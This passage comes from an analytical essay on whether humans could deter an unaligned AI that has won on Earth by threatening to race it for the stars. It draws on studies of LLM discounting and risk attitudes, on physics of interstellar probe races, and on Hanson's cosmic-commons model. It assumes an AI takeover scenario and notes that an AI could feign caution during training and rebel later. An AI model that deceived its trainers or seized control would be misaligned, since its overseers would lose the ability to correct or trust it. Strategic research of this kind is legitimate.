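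In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire and found that k was below 0.005 per day for the models they tested, compared with about 0.013 for people. On a hyperbolic curve with k at 0.005, a reward loses half its value in 200 days, much faster than on an exponential curve at 1% a year. After two million years, though, it still keeps about one part in 3.7 million, so a galaxy of a hundred billion stars would be worth about 27,000 solar systems today. The exponential curve makes the same galaxy effectively worthless. Choices about the next few years don't show which curve a future AI would follow over millions of years.

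The models' patience isn't stable either. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had models reason step by step, a four-billion-parameter model became less patient and an eight-billion-parameter model became more patient. In another test, they gave 30 models a deadline of one to five years and a choice between $20,000 after six months and a much larger sum after ten years. Only the smaller sum could arrive before the deadline. The four-billion-parameter model chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of where that option appeared in the question. Only leading commercial models chose the smaller sum in at least 95% of cases. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered smaller sums with delays of up to six months and found no consistent discounting in most of the models it tested.

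Some of these answers may simply imitate people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model, asked to explain its choice, replied that it had no use for money and had estimated a discount rate common among humans. A model's account of its own reasoning is not very reliable, but this one is plausible.

### Attitudes to risk, and how far to trust them

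Attitudes to risk matter because a linear AI would gamble on a war that a satiable one would refuse. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered current models a choice between a sure payment and a coin flip, and varied the payment until the model was indifferent. For a coin flip between 20 tokens and nothing, older OpenAI models accepted noticeably less than the average payoff of 10 (about 7.6 for GPT-4.1), while GPT-5.6 was almost exactly risk-neutral. On this test, newer models look more like a linear AI, which is the hardest kind to buy off.

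Mikaelson and colleagues found that four models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. The study used coin flips that paid either half or one and a half times an average amount, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average to avoid the gamble at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 from zero to 8%. An agent with logarithmic utility would give up 13%. Two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

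The researchers also told models that their tokens would determine how many extra processors they, or another AI, would receive. Processors are closer to the resources an unaligned AI might want. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became more cautious when the processors were for themselves, while GPT-5.6 didn't change its choices. No processors were actually at stake, and the test can't distinguish a dislike of risk from having little use for more processors.

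Even accurate measurements of an AI's attitude to small gambles may not predict its attitude to large ones. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of an AI whose utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.000001w). It is almost perfectly risk-neutral when the stakes are around $1,000, but it would prefer a 51% chance of $3.94 million to a 50% chance of the universe. An experimenter who tested it only with small sums would wrongly conclude that it values money linearly.

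Answers about gambles may not predict other behavior, either. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models and 547 people. They asked directly about attitudes to risk, offered lotteries, and collected the models' advice on real dilemmas people had written about, such as whether to change careers. Among the 29 models that answered consistently enough to analyze, answers to the direct questions predicted how risky the advice was, but lottery choices did not. Models often treated small lotteries as arithmetic problems and chose the option with the highest average payoff.

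Developers can also change these preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning an open model to chosen levels of risk tolerance, and its later choices closely matched those levels. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to match the choices of copies that had been given a written description of a risk-averse character. The training worked well on the two Gemma models and less well on the two Qwen models, and some of the caution carried over to hypothetical gambles with astronomical stakes. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, so training for one of these preferences may also partly produce another.

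Today's preferences are therefore a poor guide to the next model's, which may differ by design or by accident. An unaligned AI is also one whose design failed. As Forethought acknowledges, an AI that already has ambitious long-term goals could give cautious answers throughout its training and rebel later. The experiments show that language models' preferences need not all have the same shape, but they can't rule out a patient AI that values resources linearly, which a threat against expansion would influence most.

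### What people want from the stars

How much the human-aligned side can offer depends on its own preferences. Suppose people place 90% of the total value on keeping Earth and the solar system safe and 10% on the rest of the stars, in proportion to the share they get. With a 40% chance of winning a war, they can expect at most 0.4 from fighting. A peace in which the AI gets all the stars beyond the solar system would be worth 0.9 to them. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 60% chance of winning would accept any share above 60%, so the two sides have plenty of room for a deal without any threat. They would have almost none if people valued the stars as the AI does.

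People who care little about distant stars would also lose little by ruining them, which makes a threat to do so easier to believe. But it isn't obvious that people do care so little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) divides what a person might buy into three kinds of goods, with total value

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Here x is one person's spending on basics such as food and shelter, y is their spending on personal projects that only they value, such as simulated copies of themselves, and g is everyone's combined spending on things that all people value, such as flourishing new civilizations. The value of spending on basics levels off, while the value of the other two grows in proportion to the amount spent. A single person who controlled $100 trillion would spend $400 on basics and the rest on personal projects. Few people will ever visit another galaxy, so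 the value of one to most people would be largely moral or ideological.

Human preferences could also take the other shapes. A person who discounts the future at 1% a year has no more reason to want Andromeda than an AI that discounts at the same rate. A civilization that wanted to run as many minds as possible would have to make the same calculations about black holes. Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost by delaying space colonization counts every potential life equally, so it treats the value of starlight as proportional to the amount captured.

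A group can also value distant galaxies more than any of its members does. In the Forethought model, if ten billion people divide $100 trillion equally and act separately, they spend nothing on the shared good, because each values a dollar spent on it one five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on personal projects. If they agree to act together, each dollar a person gives up brings ten billion dollars of shared spending, and $99 trillion goes to the shared good. A human-aligned side whose members each cared only slightly about distant galaxies might therefore bargain hard for them. Forethought is very unsure what people's long-run preferences will look like. If people always devoted a fixed fraction of their resources to each kind of good, as much of their present behavior suggests, acting together would not increase the share they spent on the shared good.

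## Physical models of a race between two groups

If people carried out a threat to contest an AI's expansion into space, the AI would lose only the stars that human-aligned probes reached first. The strength of the threat is therefore limited by people's chances in a race, however much they want distant galaxies. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) calculates how quickly a technologically mature civilization could spread through the universe and examines what would happen if two groups within it competed.

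### The energy budget

Suppose a group controls resources with a total mass R. It turns a fraction f of them into probes, converts the rest into energy and uses all of that energy to launch the probes. The energy available is (1 − f)Rc². The probes' kinetic energy is (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is again 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Setting the two equal gives

γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²).

A group that turns half its resources into probes can launch them at 87% of the speed of light. If it turns only a tenth into probes, it can launch them at 99.5% of the speed of light, which is 15% faster, but it has only one fifth as many probes.

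Sandberg calculates that a group with no rival should send probes faster the farther they have to go, so that they all arrive together and the longest journey takes as little time as possible. On the fastest such schedule, the group turns about 27% of its resources into probes. But probes sent halfway to the edge would travel at only half the speed of light, which a rival could easily beat.

### Why the richer group wins

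Suppose that two groups start from the same place at the same time and want the same stars. One has twice the other's resources, and both build the same total mass of probes, equal to a fifth of the poorer group's resources and a tenth of the richer group's. The poorer group therefore has f = 0.2 and γ = 5, and its probes travel at 98.0% of the speed of light. The richer group has f = 0.1 and γ = 10, and its probes travel at 99.5% of the speed of light. Over 2.5 million light-years, roughly the distance to Andromeda, the richer group's probes arrive about 39,000 years earlier.

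Sandberg concludes that if each side can see the other's plans, the richer group takes everything by sending probes of the same mass to the same destinations as its rival and using its surplus resources to make them faster. Even a 1% advantage in resources would get its probes to Andromeda about 1,000 years earlier.

The lead shrinks quickly as both groups get faster, because neither can exceed the speed of light.

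| Poorer group's γ | Richer group's γ, with twice the resources | Richer group's lead at 2.5 million light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 305,000 years |
| 5 | 10 | 39,000 years |
| 10 | 20 | 9,500 years |
| 100 | 200 | 94 years |

The last column is also the head start the poorer group would need to arrive first. At γ = 2 no plausible head start is long enough, but at γ = 100 a century would be enough.

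### Fewer probes, sent in secret

The poorer group can do better by giving up some targets. In the example with γ = 5 and γ = 10, it could put all its energy into probes aimed at only 40% of the stars, which would raise the probes' γ to 12.5. If the richer group still sent probes everywhere at γ = 10, it would lose all of those stars. By concentrating its probes this way, a group with half its rival's resources could win almost half the targets.

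That works only if the richer group doesn't find out. Launching a probe of mass m uses up γm of a group's resources, counting the probe itself. The richer group could therefore spend 52% of its resources on sending probes to the threatened stars at γ = 13, and the other 48% would still be enough to send probes to the remaining stars at γ = 8. In this example it gets all its targets, though it reaches the uncontested ones a little later, whereas Sandberg expects a group that reallocates in this way to miss some of its targets, at least at first.

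So a poorer group has good reason to hide its targets and choose some at random. Sandberg expects secrecy and randomized strategies to be important, but does not estimate how easily anyone could hide a launch.

### Leaving early or waiting for better probes

A head start helps most in races to nearby destinations. In the example, the poorer group needs a head start of 39,000 years to reach Andromeda before its rival, but only about 24 days to reach the nearest star first.

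Over long distances, it can be better to wait and build faster probes. A probe that leaves after a delay d at speed v₂ overtakes one that left earlier at speed v₁ if

d < L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂),

where L is the distance. For probes close to the speed of light and a target a billion light-years away, a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth a year's wait. For Andromeda, a year's wait requires a gain of about four parts in ten million. For the nearest star, 4.25 light-years away, a group whose probes travel at half the speed of light would have to make them 13% faster.

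In *To reduce astronomical waste*, Armstrong argued that waiting even a million years would be worthwhile to gain 0.1% in speed, except for reaching the closest galaxies. That advice is for a civilization without competitors. In a race, by Sandberg's formula, a civilization that waits a million years for 0.1% more speed arrives first only at targets more than about a billion light-years away.

Several commenters on the essay raised the problem of rivals. One imagined a group that launches probes at 95% of the speed of light while another waits a million years and then launches at 99%. By the formula, the early probes would arrive first anywhere within about 23.5 million light-years, not the 40,000 the commenter estimated. If galaxies were evenly spread, that region would contain only about 20 of the four billion that the faster probes could reach.

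Those 20 would include the Milky Way and its neighbors, though, so the patient group would find itself surrounded. Another commenter pointed out that the early launchers could then block the faster probes or prevent their launch. They might also copy or steal the better technology instead of developing it.

Sandberg suggests that rational groups might all wait until their technology has stopped improving. In that case the richer group wins as before, which gives the poorer one a motive to leave early and in secret.

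### Gathering nearby resources first

A group can also start slowly, settle the nearest stars and use the resources there to launch much faster probes. Its resources grow with the cube of the time it spends expanding, so a short delay can make a large increase in speed possible.

In Sandberg's example, two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. The first controls 80% of a solar system's resources and sends its probes straight there at 83% of the speed of light, arriving after 240 years. The second can reach only 55% of the speed of light, so going straight there would take it 361 years. If it first collects nearby resources, which have a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it has to spend between 7 and 40 years collecting, because a shorter period doesn't provide enough energy and a longer one gives the first group too much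 of a head start.

The example leaves out the time needed to put the new resources to use. Armstrong and Sandberg had estimated this at about 40 years, and adding 40 years to 214 would make the second group lose the race. This delay would hardly matter in a race over millions of light-years.

The first group also makes what Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake. It could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars, claimed them and then launched from there. If both groups gather nearby resources first, the richer one wins the local race and starts the long-distance race with an even larger advantage. So this strategy helps a weaker side only if the stronger side overlooks it.

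An early advantage might also grow before anyone leaves the solar system. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes an economic argument that an actor with more than half of the world's resources would produce a growing share of the world's output if it didn't trade. A human-aligned side that was slightly behind when it made its threat could be far behind by the time it launched spacecraft.

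### What limits speed

The richer group keeps its advantage only while it can use extra energy to send faster probes. Above some speed, problems with braking, dust or heat will make going faster impractical.

Sandberg calculates that even with a perfect braking rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, a probe must weigh at least 3.7 times as much as its payload to stop from γ = 2, and 19.9 times as much to stop from γ = 10. With a fusion rocket, it must weigh about 64,000 times as much as its payload to stop from γ = 2. The need to brake also reduces the richer group's lead. If both groups in the original example have perfect rockets and must land the same payload, the richer group can reach only about γ = 7 instead of 10, and its lead at Andromeda falls from 39,000 years to about 26,000.

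A probe might save fuel by braking with a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field pushes against the thin gas between the stars. According to *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026), such a sail could slow a probe significantly, but it would be tens or hundreds of kilometers across and weigh tonnes. A probe weighing a few grams could not use one.

Dust is the least predictable of the three limits. Sandberg supposes that a probe can't survive hitting a grain with enough energy to break every chemical bond in it, which for diamond is about 66 megajoules per kilogram. The limit is then

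γ = 1 + km/(m_dust c²),

where k is that energy per kilogram, m is the probe's mass and m_dust is the grain's. For a grain of 2.5 micrograms, a 30-gram probe could travel at no more than 13% of the speed of light and a 5-kilogram probe at no more than 91%. A 15-tonne probe could exceed γ = 4,000, so dust would hardly limit it. A richer group can therefore keep buying speed for a while by building heavier probes with more shielding.

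Nobody knows how often a probe would meet a grain that large. Typical interstellar grains are more than a million times lighter, and if there were no heavier ones, braking would limit a probe to a much lower speed than dust would. But some recent observations suggest that large grains are more common than astronomers expected. Sandberg estimates that the widest grain a probe would hit while crossing the Milky Way's disk could be 7,000 to 20 million times as wide as the typical grain it would meet over the distance from Earth to the Sun.

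Detailed calculations exist mainly for slower craft. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) studied speeds from 5% to 50% of the speed of light in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*. They found that at 20%, dust would wear away about half a millimeter of a probe's surface on the way to Alpha Centauri. Simulations that Bailer-Jones cites suggest that a centimeter of graphite or quartz would stop all but the largest grains at 5 to 10% of the speed of light, but nobody has tested this at such speeds. Because no shield would stop the very largest grains, Bailer-Jones suggests sending a swarm of probes.

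Gangwar (2026), in *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium*, finds that interstellar gas barely slows a fast, heavy probe but severely heats its front surface. At γ = 2, by Sandberg's figures, the heating is about 46 kilowatts per square meter, or about 34 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A cube one meter across would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12.2, while a meter-long cylinder with a front of one square centimeter could go up to γ = 96 before reaching it. Gangwar favors needle-like probes for the same reason, and Bailer-Jones expects long, thin probes because they would collide with less material.

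Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, propose a much lower safe speed inside galaxies. Above γ = 1.3, or about 64% of the speed of light, protons hitting the hull start to produce showers of other particles. Sandberg thinks a thick shield or a system that deflects the protons might cope with this at modest speeds. In the emptier space between galaxies, Yurtsever and Wilkinson find no serious obstacle from background radiation until γ is around 100 million. The maximum speed could therefore be anywhere from about two thirds of the speed of light to almost the speed of light, and it may well be lower for the first trips within the Milky Way than for journeys between galaxies.

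### Racing at the ceiling

Two rivals could both reach the ceiling even if one had far fewer resources. Sandberg calculates that a solar system's worth of resources could send 5,400 tonnes of probes at γ = 3.7 to each of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe. A rival with a millionth of those resources could still send 5.4 kilograms to each star.

Once both sides' probes travel at top speed, extra resources can buy only more probes. Sandberg compares them to lottery tickets. If every probe heading for a star has the same chance of being the first to arrive in working order, a side that sends one probe for every two of its rival's will win a third of the stars. (Sandberg gives the chance of winning as the ratio of the two sides' resources. That only makes sense as odds, because two equal sides can't both be certain to win.)

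The poorer side may therefore launch probes that will probably fail, since a few successes are better than none. The richer side can use its extra resources to secure the safest targets, leaving its rival the riskier ones.

A head start matters far more when probes travel at the maximum speed than when they travel slower, because nothing can overtake the probes that left first. The lottery odds apply only if both sides launch at about the same time, or if luck on the journey matters more than the head start. If every probe flew at exactly the same speed and none failed, a side that launched everything one day early would win every star.

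Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, found a similar effect on a much larger scale. In that model, two civilizations have the same top speed, and whichever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. The younger one starts to expand when it sees the first light from the older one's expansion, three billion light-years away. A higher top speed helps the younger civilization up to a point, because it can go farther before cosmic expansion stops it. But it also means the older civilization's probes follow closely behind their own light. By Olson's formula, the younger civilization does best when the top speed is about 74% of the speed of light. At 99%, it gets less than 1% of the volume it would have claimed without a rival.

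The place of launch also matters in this geometry. Suppose both sides have a top speed of half the speed of light, and the human-aligned side launches two years after the AI. If it launched from the same solar system as the AI, it would reach no targets first. If it launched from a base four light-years away, it would reach about 37% of distant targets first, all of them on the base's side of the sky.

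If the maximum speed of probes is low, stopping to relaunch them also matters. Cosmic expansion limits a probe launched once at half the speed of light to about 4 billion light-years from home. If the probe stops every billion years and relaunches using local material, it can go 86% farther, and the volume within reach grows more than sixfold. At 80% of the speed of light, the gain in distance is 60%. A side that relaunched its probes could claim galaxies that a rival with the same top speed but no relaunches would never reach.

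### What the model takes for granted

Sandberg assumes that both groups can turn matter into energy without loss. Real launches would be less efficient, which would help the richer group. In the fusion reaction that Armstrong and Sandberg considered for their rockets, only 0.375% of the fuel's mass becomes energy. If launches in the original example were only that efficient, the two groups' probes would travel at 17% and 25% of the speed of light, and the richer group would reach Andromeda 4.7 million years earlier instead of 39,000. Both groups would also be less likely to reach the ceiling, where the poorer group has its best chance.

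Another assumption is that nobody can take a star that somebody else has claimed, because the owner could destroy the star's resources first. This is much less plausible when the race is close than when one side leads by thousands of years. If a newly arrived probe needs 40 years to build up an industry, a rival that lands ten years later would find the system only partly developed and perhaps poorly defended.

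The model also requires self-replicating probes that can hit very distant targets with only small course corrections. It assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that dark energy is constant.

The assumption that both groups have the same technology is probably the most doubtful one for a race against an AI. Sandberg had in mind two factions of one mature civilization. An AI that designed better rockets could beat a richer human-aligned side. For example, if the AI could brake from 99% of the speed of light and its rivals only from 80%, it would reach Andromeda about 600,000 years before them, and extra launch energy would not help them catch up.

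### What a threat to contest is worth

These results give a value for d in the deterrence condition, s ≥ p(1 − rd). For a threat to contest, d is the fraction of the stars that human-aligned probes would reach first. Suppose that the AI has a 60% chance of winning a conflict, that it is certain the race would follow, and that both sides have equal technology and launch at the same time. For cases below the ceiling, suppose also that each side can see the other's plans.

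| Human-aligned side's resources relative to the AI's | Stars it wins below the ceiling | Least the AI accepts | Stars it wins at the ceiling | Least the AI accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | all | nothing | 67% | 20% |
| Equal | about half | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Half as much | none | 60% | 33% | 40% |
| One ninth as much | none | 60% | 10% | 54% |

If the human-aligned side is stronger than the AI, the threat is very powerful below the ceiling and still useful at the ceiling. If the two sides are equal, the threat can roughly halve what the AI would demand, both below the ceiling and at it. If the human-aligned side is weaker, the threat is worthless below the ceiling unless that side can surprise the AI. At the ceiling, a weaker side's threat has some value, in proportion to the number of probes that side can send.

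The relevant resources are those each side could use for probes after the AI had won on Earth. By then the AI might control most of the Sun's output, while its enemies would have only what they had hidden or moved elsewhere. So even if its enemies had been as strong as the AI or stronger before the conflict, their threat would probably correspond to one of the lower rows of the table.

It could avoid this by launching before any conflict began. If those probes traveled at the maximum attainable speed, they would stay ahead however rich the AI later became. But to give the AI a reason to keep the peace, they would have to obey a later signal either to settle the stars or to leave them to the AI. A signal sent one year after launch would take 99 years to catch a probe traveling at 99% of the speed of light, which is long before the probe would reach another galaxy. The AI would have to trust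 that the probes would obey and that nobody would send the wrong signal. It would also have a strong reason to launch its own probes first.

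## Models of whether a long race burns its prize

So far, the value of a threat to contest has depended only on which stars the AI would fail to reach first. But a race could also use up the stars if each side kept turning them into more or faster probes. With two equal sides and a 60% chance of winning a conflict, the AI would accept as little as 30% of the stars instead of fighting and then racing. If the race also consumed half of whatever each side won, the AI would accept as little as 15%. If the race consumed only a millionth, the figure would stay at about 30%. This waste strengthens the threat only if a peace agreement would prevent it, because sides that would race anyway lose the same resources with or without an agreement.

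### A frontier that selects for speed

The phrase "burning the cosmic commons" comes from the title of a 1998 paper by the economist Robin Hanson. In the paper's model, colonists travel as seeds and land at oases, which are stars or other places with concentrated useful resources. Each seed grows into a colony that launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so the first seed to land at one keeps it. The model also assumes that technology has stopped improving.

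If a colony spends s years at its oasis and its seeds then fly x light-years at speed v, its descendants advance at an average speed of

x / (s + x/v).

The colonists also have to replace themselves. Let R(s) be the resources a colony has after s years, C the cost of one seed, and A(x) the number of seeds that must leave for one to survive a trip of x light-years. The number of surviving seeds per colony is then

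G = R(s) / (C × A(x)).

The colonists with the highest average speed, among those who keep G at 1 or more, eventually occupy the frontier. Hanson doesn't assume that colonists value speed at first. Those who prefer to linger fall behind, and after enough generations only descendants of those who hurried remain at the front.

An example with invented numbers shows how this determines how long a colony stays before launching. Suppose a colony needs 10 years to stop and set up. The number of seeds it can launch then doubles every year for 20 years, reaching about a million, and stops growing because the easy material has run out. The seeds fly at almost the speed of light, and dust destroys half of the remaining seeds in each light-year. A colony that launches after 10 years of growth has about a thousand seeds, enough for one to survive 10 light-years, so the average speed of expansion, including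 the stay, is a third of the speed of light. If the colony launches after the full 20 years of growth, one of its million seeds survives 20 light-years, and the average rises to 40% of the speed of light. If it launches 30 years after setting up, it has no more seeds than it had at 20 years, and the average falls back to a third.

Hanson proves that, if seeds face a constant risk per light-year, colonists at the front never launch them before local growth begins to slow. The same reasoning would apply to the first departure from the solar system if the earliest colonists wanted their descendants to stay in front.

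On average, only one of the seeds launched from a frontier oasis survives to settle another. If two survived in the example, the colonists could aim one light-year farther, lose half of them and still replace themselves. They would then pull ahead of everyone who had not aimed farther. Frontier colonists would also give up a great deal for tougher seeds. A trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far.

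### What the frontier leaves behind

Bad luck makes most lineages fall behind the front and find more and more oases already taken. They respond by staying longer at each stop, trying poorer oases and putting more effort into finding free ones. They still don't settle down, because Hanson assumes that they keep their ancestors' preferences and won't accept growth below a certain rate. They therefore ignore resources that take a long time to extract.

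Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash but hardly touches the slow-burning trunks. The front leaves behind abandoned mines, wrecked seeds, a few oases that nobody reached, and enormous amounts of starlight and stellar matter that nobody had time to use. Hanson wrote the paper partly to ask whether aliens could have passed through our region without leaving obvious signs. It cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that matter around each star blocked less than 1% of its light.

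The title is therefore easy to misread, because Hanson shows that a frontier would burn whatever helps it move quickly but never estimates what fraction of all resources that is. It could be most of them or less than a millionth. A second, slower wave of colonists could live on what the first left behind. At 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume that the first wave did.

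Later arrivals may not be needed to rebuild what the race depletes. A 2008 chapter by Hanson, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, adds colonists who give up the race. A lineage can occasionally divert a tiny fraction of its resources at oases far behind the front and still remain competitive for a long time. If launching seeds doesn't quite exhaust an oasis, the few colonists left there can rebuild it and send seeds to deserted neighbors. Before long, almost every oasis in the region is well developed. The chapter assumes that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it, so the first colonists to develop one can keep it.

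This changes how much an AI would lose in a race. Selection for speed only weakly affects what these settlers want, so Hanson thinks their goals could be more or less arbitrary. An AI that wanted paperclips could have a frontier that behaved like a swarm of locusts and still end up with regions full of paperclips, losing only the resources the frontier had burned on the way through.

Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that these assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. The chapter offers this as a baseline to compare with other possibilities.

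### Racing now and settling later

In a 2012 reply to Hanson, the settlers choose their strategy deliberately. Two neighboring civilizations begin to spread at the same time. One cares only about spreading quickly, while the other wants to fill the stars with happy people. The second can race exactly as the first does until it reaches the farthest galaxies it can, and only then turn to making people happy.

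Carrying that intention would slow a probe very little. A self-replicating probe already needs an AI, star maps and a library of technical knowledge, so instructions for later use might take up only a billionth more storage. Because the rest of the probe weighs far more than its memory, the extra instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years at nearly light speed, that is a delay of about four days. Random differences in routes and accidents would matter far more. The one-in-a-trillion figure is a guess, but even if it were a million times too low, the delay would be only about 10,000 years.

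If territory were unlimited, even that handicap would eventually decide the race, because the faster probes could surround the slower ones and take everything beyond them. Cosmic expansion prevents this by limiting how far anyone can go. It also removes the motive for waste near the end, because a colony at the last reachable galaxy has nowhere to send probes. A colony with a billion years of empty galaxies ahead of it still has a reason to take apart a solar system for a little more speed.

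The argument also relies on digital instructions being much harder to corrupt than genes. Probes can compare redundant copies and correct errors, so a civilization's goals need not drift toward expansion for its own sake. But this only prevents locusts from appearing by accident. If somebody deliberately launches locust-like probes at the start, error correction preserves their goals too.

One objection to the reply is that colonists would need a lot of self-control to compete as ruthlessly as anyone for billions of years and then stop. This may be easier for a programmed probe than for a society of people. A more serious objection is that the settlers may never be able to stop devoting resources to defense if their neighbors keep attacking. The strategy also protects a civilization's share of the stars without reducing what the race consumes, since both civilizations still burn as much as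 they need for speed until the frontier has passed.

### What speed costs

In the analysis of space races described earlier, Sandberg concludes that reaching high speeds requires very few resources. The volume of space that a civilization must harvest to power its probes grows in proportion to the energy they need, so the radius of that volume grows only with the cube root of the energy. Even for γ = 100 million, far beyond any likely speed ceiling, the radius is only 464 times the radius for γ = 2. The solar system alone can supply enough energy for γ = 2.

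A probe with a 5-kilogram payload and a perfect rocket for braking from γ = 10 (99.5% of the speed of light) weighs about 100 kilograms. Sending one to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe takes 10²⁵ kilograms of matter and energy together, less than twice the mass of the Earth. If the launch energy came from fusion that turned only 0.375% of its fuel into energy, the fuel would weigh a little more than Jupiter.

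Shorter trips take even less energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the minimum energy to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than a minute of the Sun's output. The kinetic energy formula gives about 14 seconds. At that rate, launching one probe for each of a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way would take less than three minutes of the Sun's output, not counting losses in the launcher or fuel for braking.

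By April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had taken a similar view in an exchange with Wei Dai under *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Greenblatt thought a tiny fraction of resources would be enough for an absurd number of probes at nearly maximal speed, so burning more would gain nothing. He called a tragedy of the commons possible but "pretty unlikely", partly because he doubted that many of the parties would have locust-like values. He also said he had not looked into the question seriously and might be completely wrong.

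Wei Dai, who had learned from Hanson's paper to think of space as a commons, objected that a probe's kinetic energy rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light. Anyone who wants to beat a rival travelling at 99% of that speed must use far more energy to go slightly faster. Another participant answered that the extra speed soon stops being useful. Going from γ = 10 to γ = 100 takes 11 times as much energy and shortens a trip by only 0.5%.

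Both points are correct. Being half of 1% faster hardly changes how much of the universe a civilization can reach, but over a billion light-years it gives a lead of about five million years, which is decisive if the first to arrive keeps the star. Rivals might therefore keep using more resources to outpace each other until they reached the speed ceiling, long after their combined gain from going faster had become trivial.

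After that, Sandberg sees only two reasons to keep spending. The route may be so dangerous that a side must send huge numbers of probes for any to survive, or a side may try to win tied races by sending more probes than its rival. Either could absorb any amount of resources. But if all the launches took place in the solar system, the two sides could burn at most one solar system out of 10²² stars. They could cause large-scale waste only if their colonies joined the race too.

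### How many hops

How many colonies would do so depends on how far a probe can travel without stopping. A colony has something to race for only if untouched systems are within range when it is ready to launch. If territory extends to a distance D and the longest practical hop is L, the colonies more than one hop from the outer edge make up (1 − L/D)³ of the total. For the reachable universe, D is at most about 16.5 billion light-years.

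| Longest practical hop | Colonies with untouched systems in range, and most the race can burn if they burn everything | Most it can burn if they use up only their planets |
|---|---|---|
| All the way to the edge | only the starting system | almost nothing |
| Half the distance to the edge | 12.5% | 0.02% |
| A tenth of the distance | 73% | 0.1% |
| 100 million light-years | 98% | 0.13% |

The last row corresponds to Wei Dai's suggestion that direct flights might become impractical or uncompetitive beyond about ten times the average distance between neighboring galaxies. The figures are upper limits because a colony that could join the race might not find doing so worthwhile.

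Hop length also matters because selection needs many generations. Suppose the faster lineages establish 1% more colonies per generation than the slower ones. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 20 light-years takes 5,000 generations, after which the faster lineages have gained on the slower ones by a factor of 4 × 10²¹. Reaching the edge of the reachable universe in hops of 100 million light-years takes about 165 generations, and the factor is only about five, while over one or two hops selection has almost no effect.

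Hanson assumes short hops and that no seed can cross a million light-years both reliably and quickly. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to settle everything in two or three stages relies on very long hops. Whether such hops are possible depends largely on dust. If there were ten times as much dust as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate, almost no small probe would survive the longest journey, and probes would have to stop along the way.

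Later in the discussion under Dai's post, a participant who had once thought Hanson was probably right had looked into the question over the previous year. They now thought that probes could probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, and that this would probably be more efficient than making many. Values would then have little room to evolve toward expansion for its own sake, although travel between galaxies might leave more. They gave about a 30% chance that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of a galaxy's resources, but stressed that nobody yet had a strong argument either way. Even that chance is much larger than the risks that Bostrom thought would justify delaying a civilization's expansion by millions of years.

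Competition may favor long hops where feasible. A probe that lands in the middle of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across needs at least 50,000 years to spread to the edges. A rival that aims separate probes at individual stars reaches all of them at about the same time. The rival could launch tens of thousands of years later and still reach many of the outer stars first. But it would have to predict where each star would be when its probe arrived, which is much harder for a galaxy a billion light-years away than for the Milky Way.

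### How fast a colony can burn a star

The table's two loss figures differ by a factor of about 750 because the Sun's planets together have only about 0.13% of its mass. A colony that relied on starlight would burn even less. In the 40 years that Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for building up an industry, the Sun radiates about three trillionths of the energy contained in its mass. Even in a million years it radiates less than a ten-millionth, so a colony that relied on starlight and launched within that time could waste very little of its star.

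How quickly a colony can consume a star probably matters more than the length of hops. If stars burn slowly, a race with millions of stops still leaves nearly all the resources untouched, as in Hanson's picture of the unburned trunks. But if a colony can consume a whole star quickly, up to 73% of the resources are at risk even when each hop covers a tenth of the distance to the edge.

Wei Dai suggested that colonies could harvest a star quickly by feeding its matter to small black holes, which give off energy as they evaporate. Known physics doesn't rule this out, but nobody has worked out how long it would take to dismantle a star, make the black holes and capture what they emit. The other side of the exchange expected the frontier to be far away by then. A colony that needed a million years would have little effect on a race between probes traveling at nearly the speed of light, because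 any probes it then launched would be a million light-years behind.

But the share of mass consumed may understate what an AI loses. Planets contain a large part of the rock and metal that colonists can easily reach, so a race that consumed 0.13% of the mass could badly hurt an AI that wanted to build solid objects, while hardly affecting one that wanted energy.

Sandberg warns that it could also matter when colonists use their energy. If the disputed aestivation argument is right, a race would do most of its damage by making colonists use energy now for fear that somebody else would take it. Even a race with probes that take few resources could then destroy most of the value of the stars.

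### Fighting at the destination

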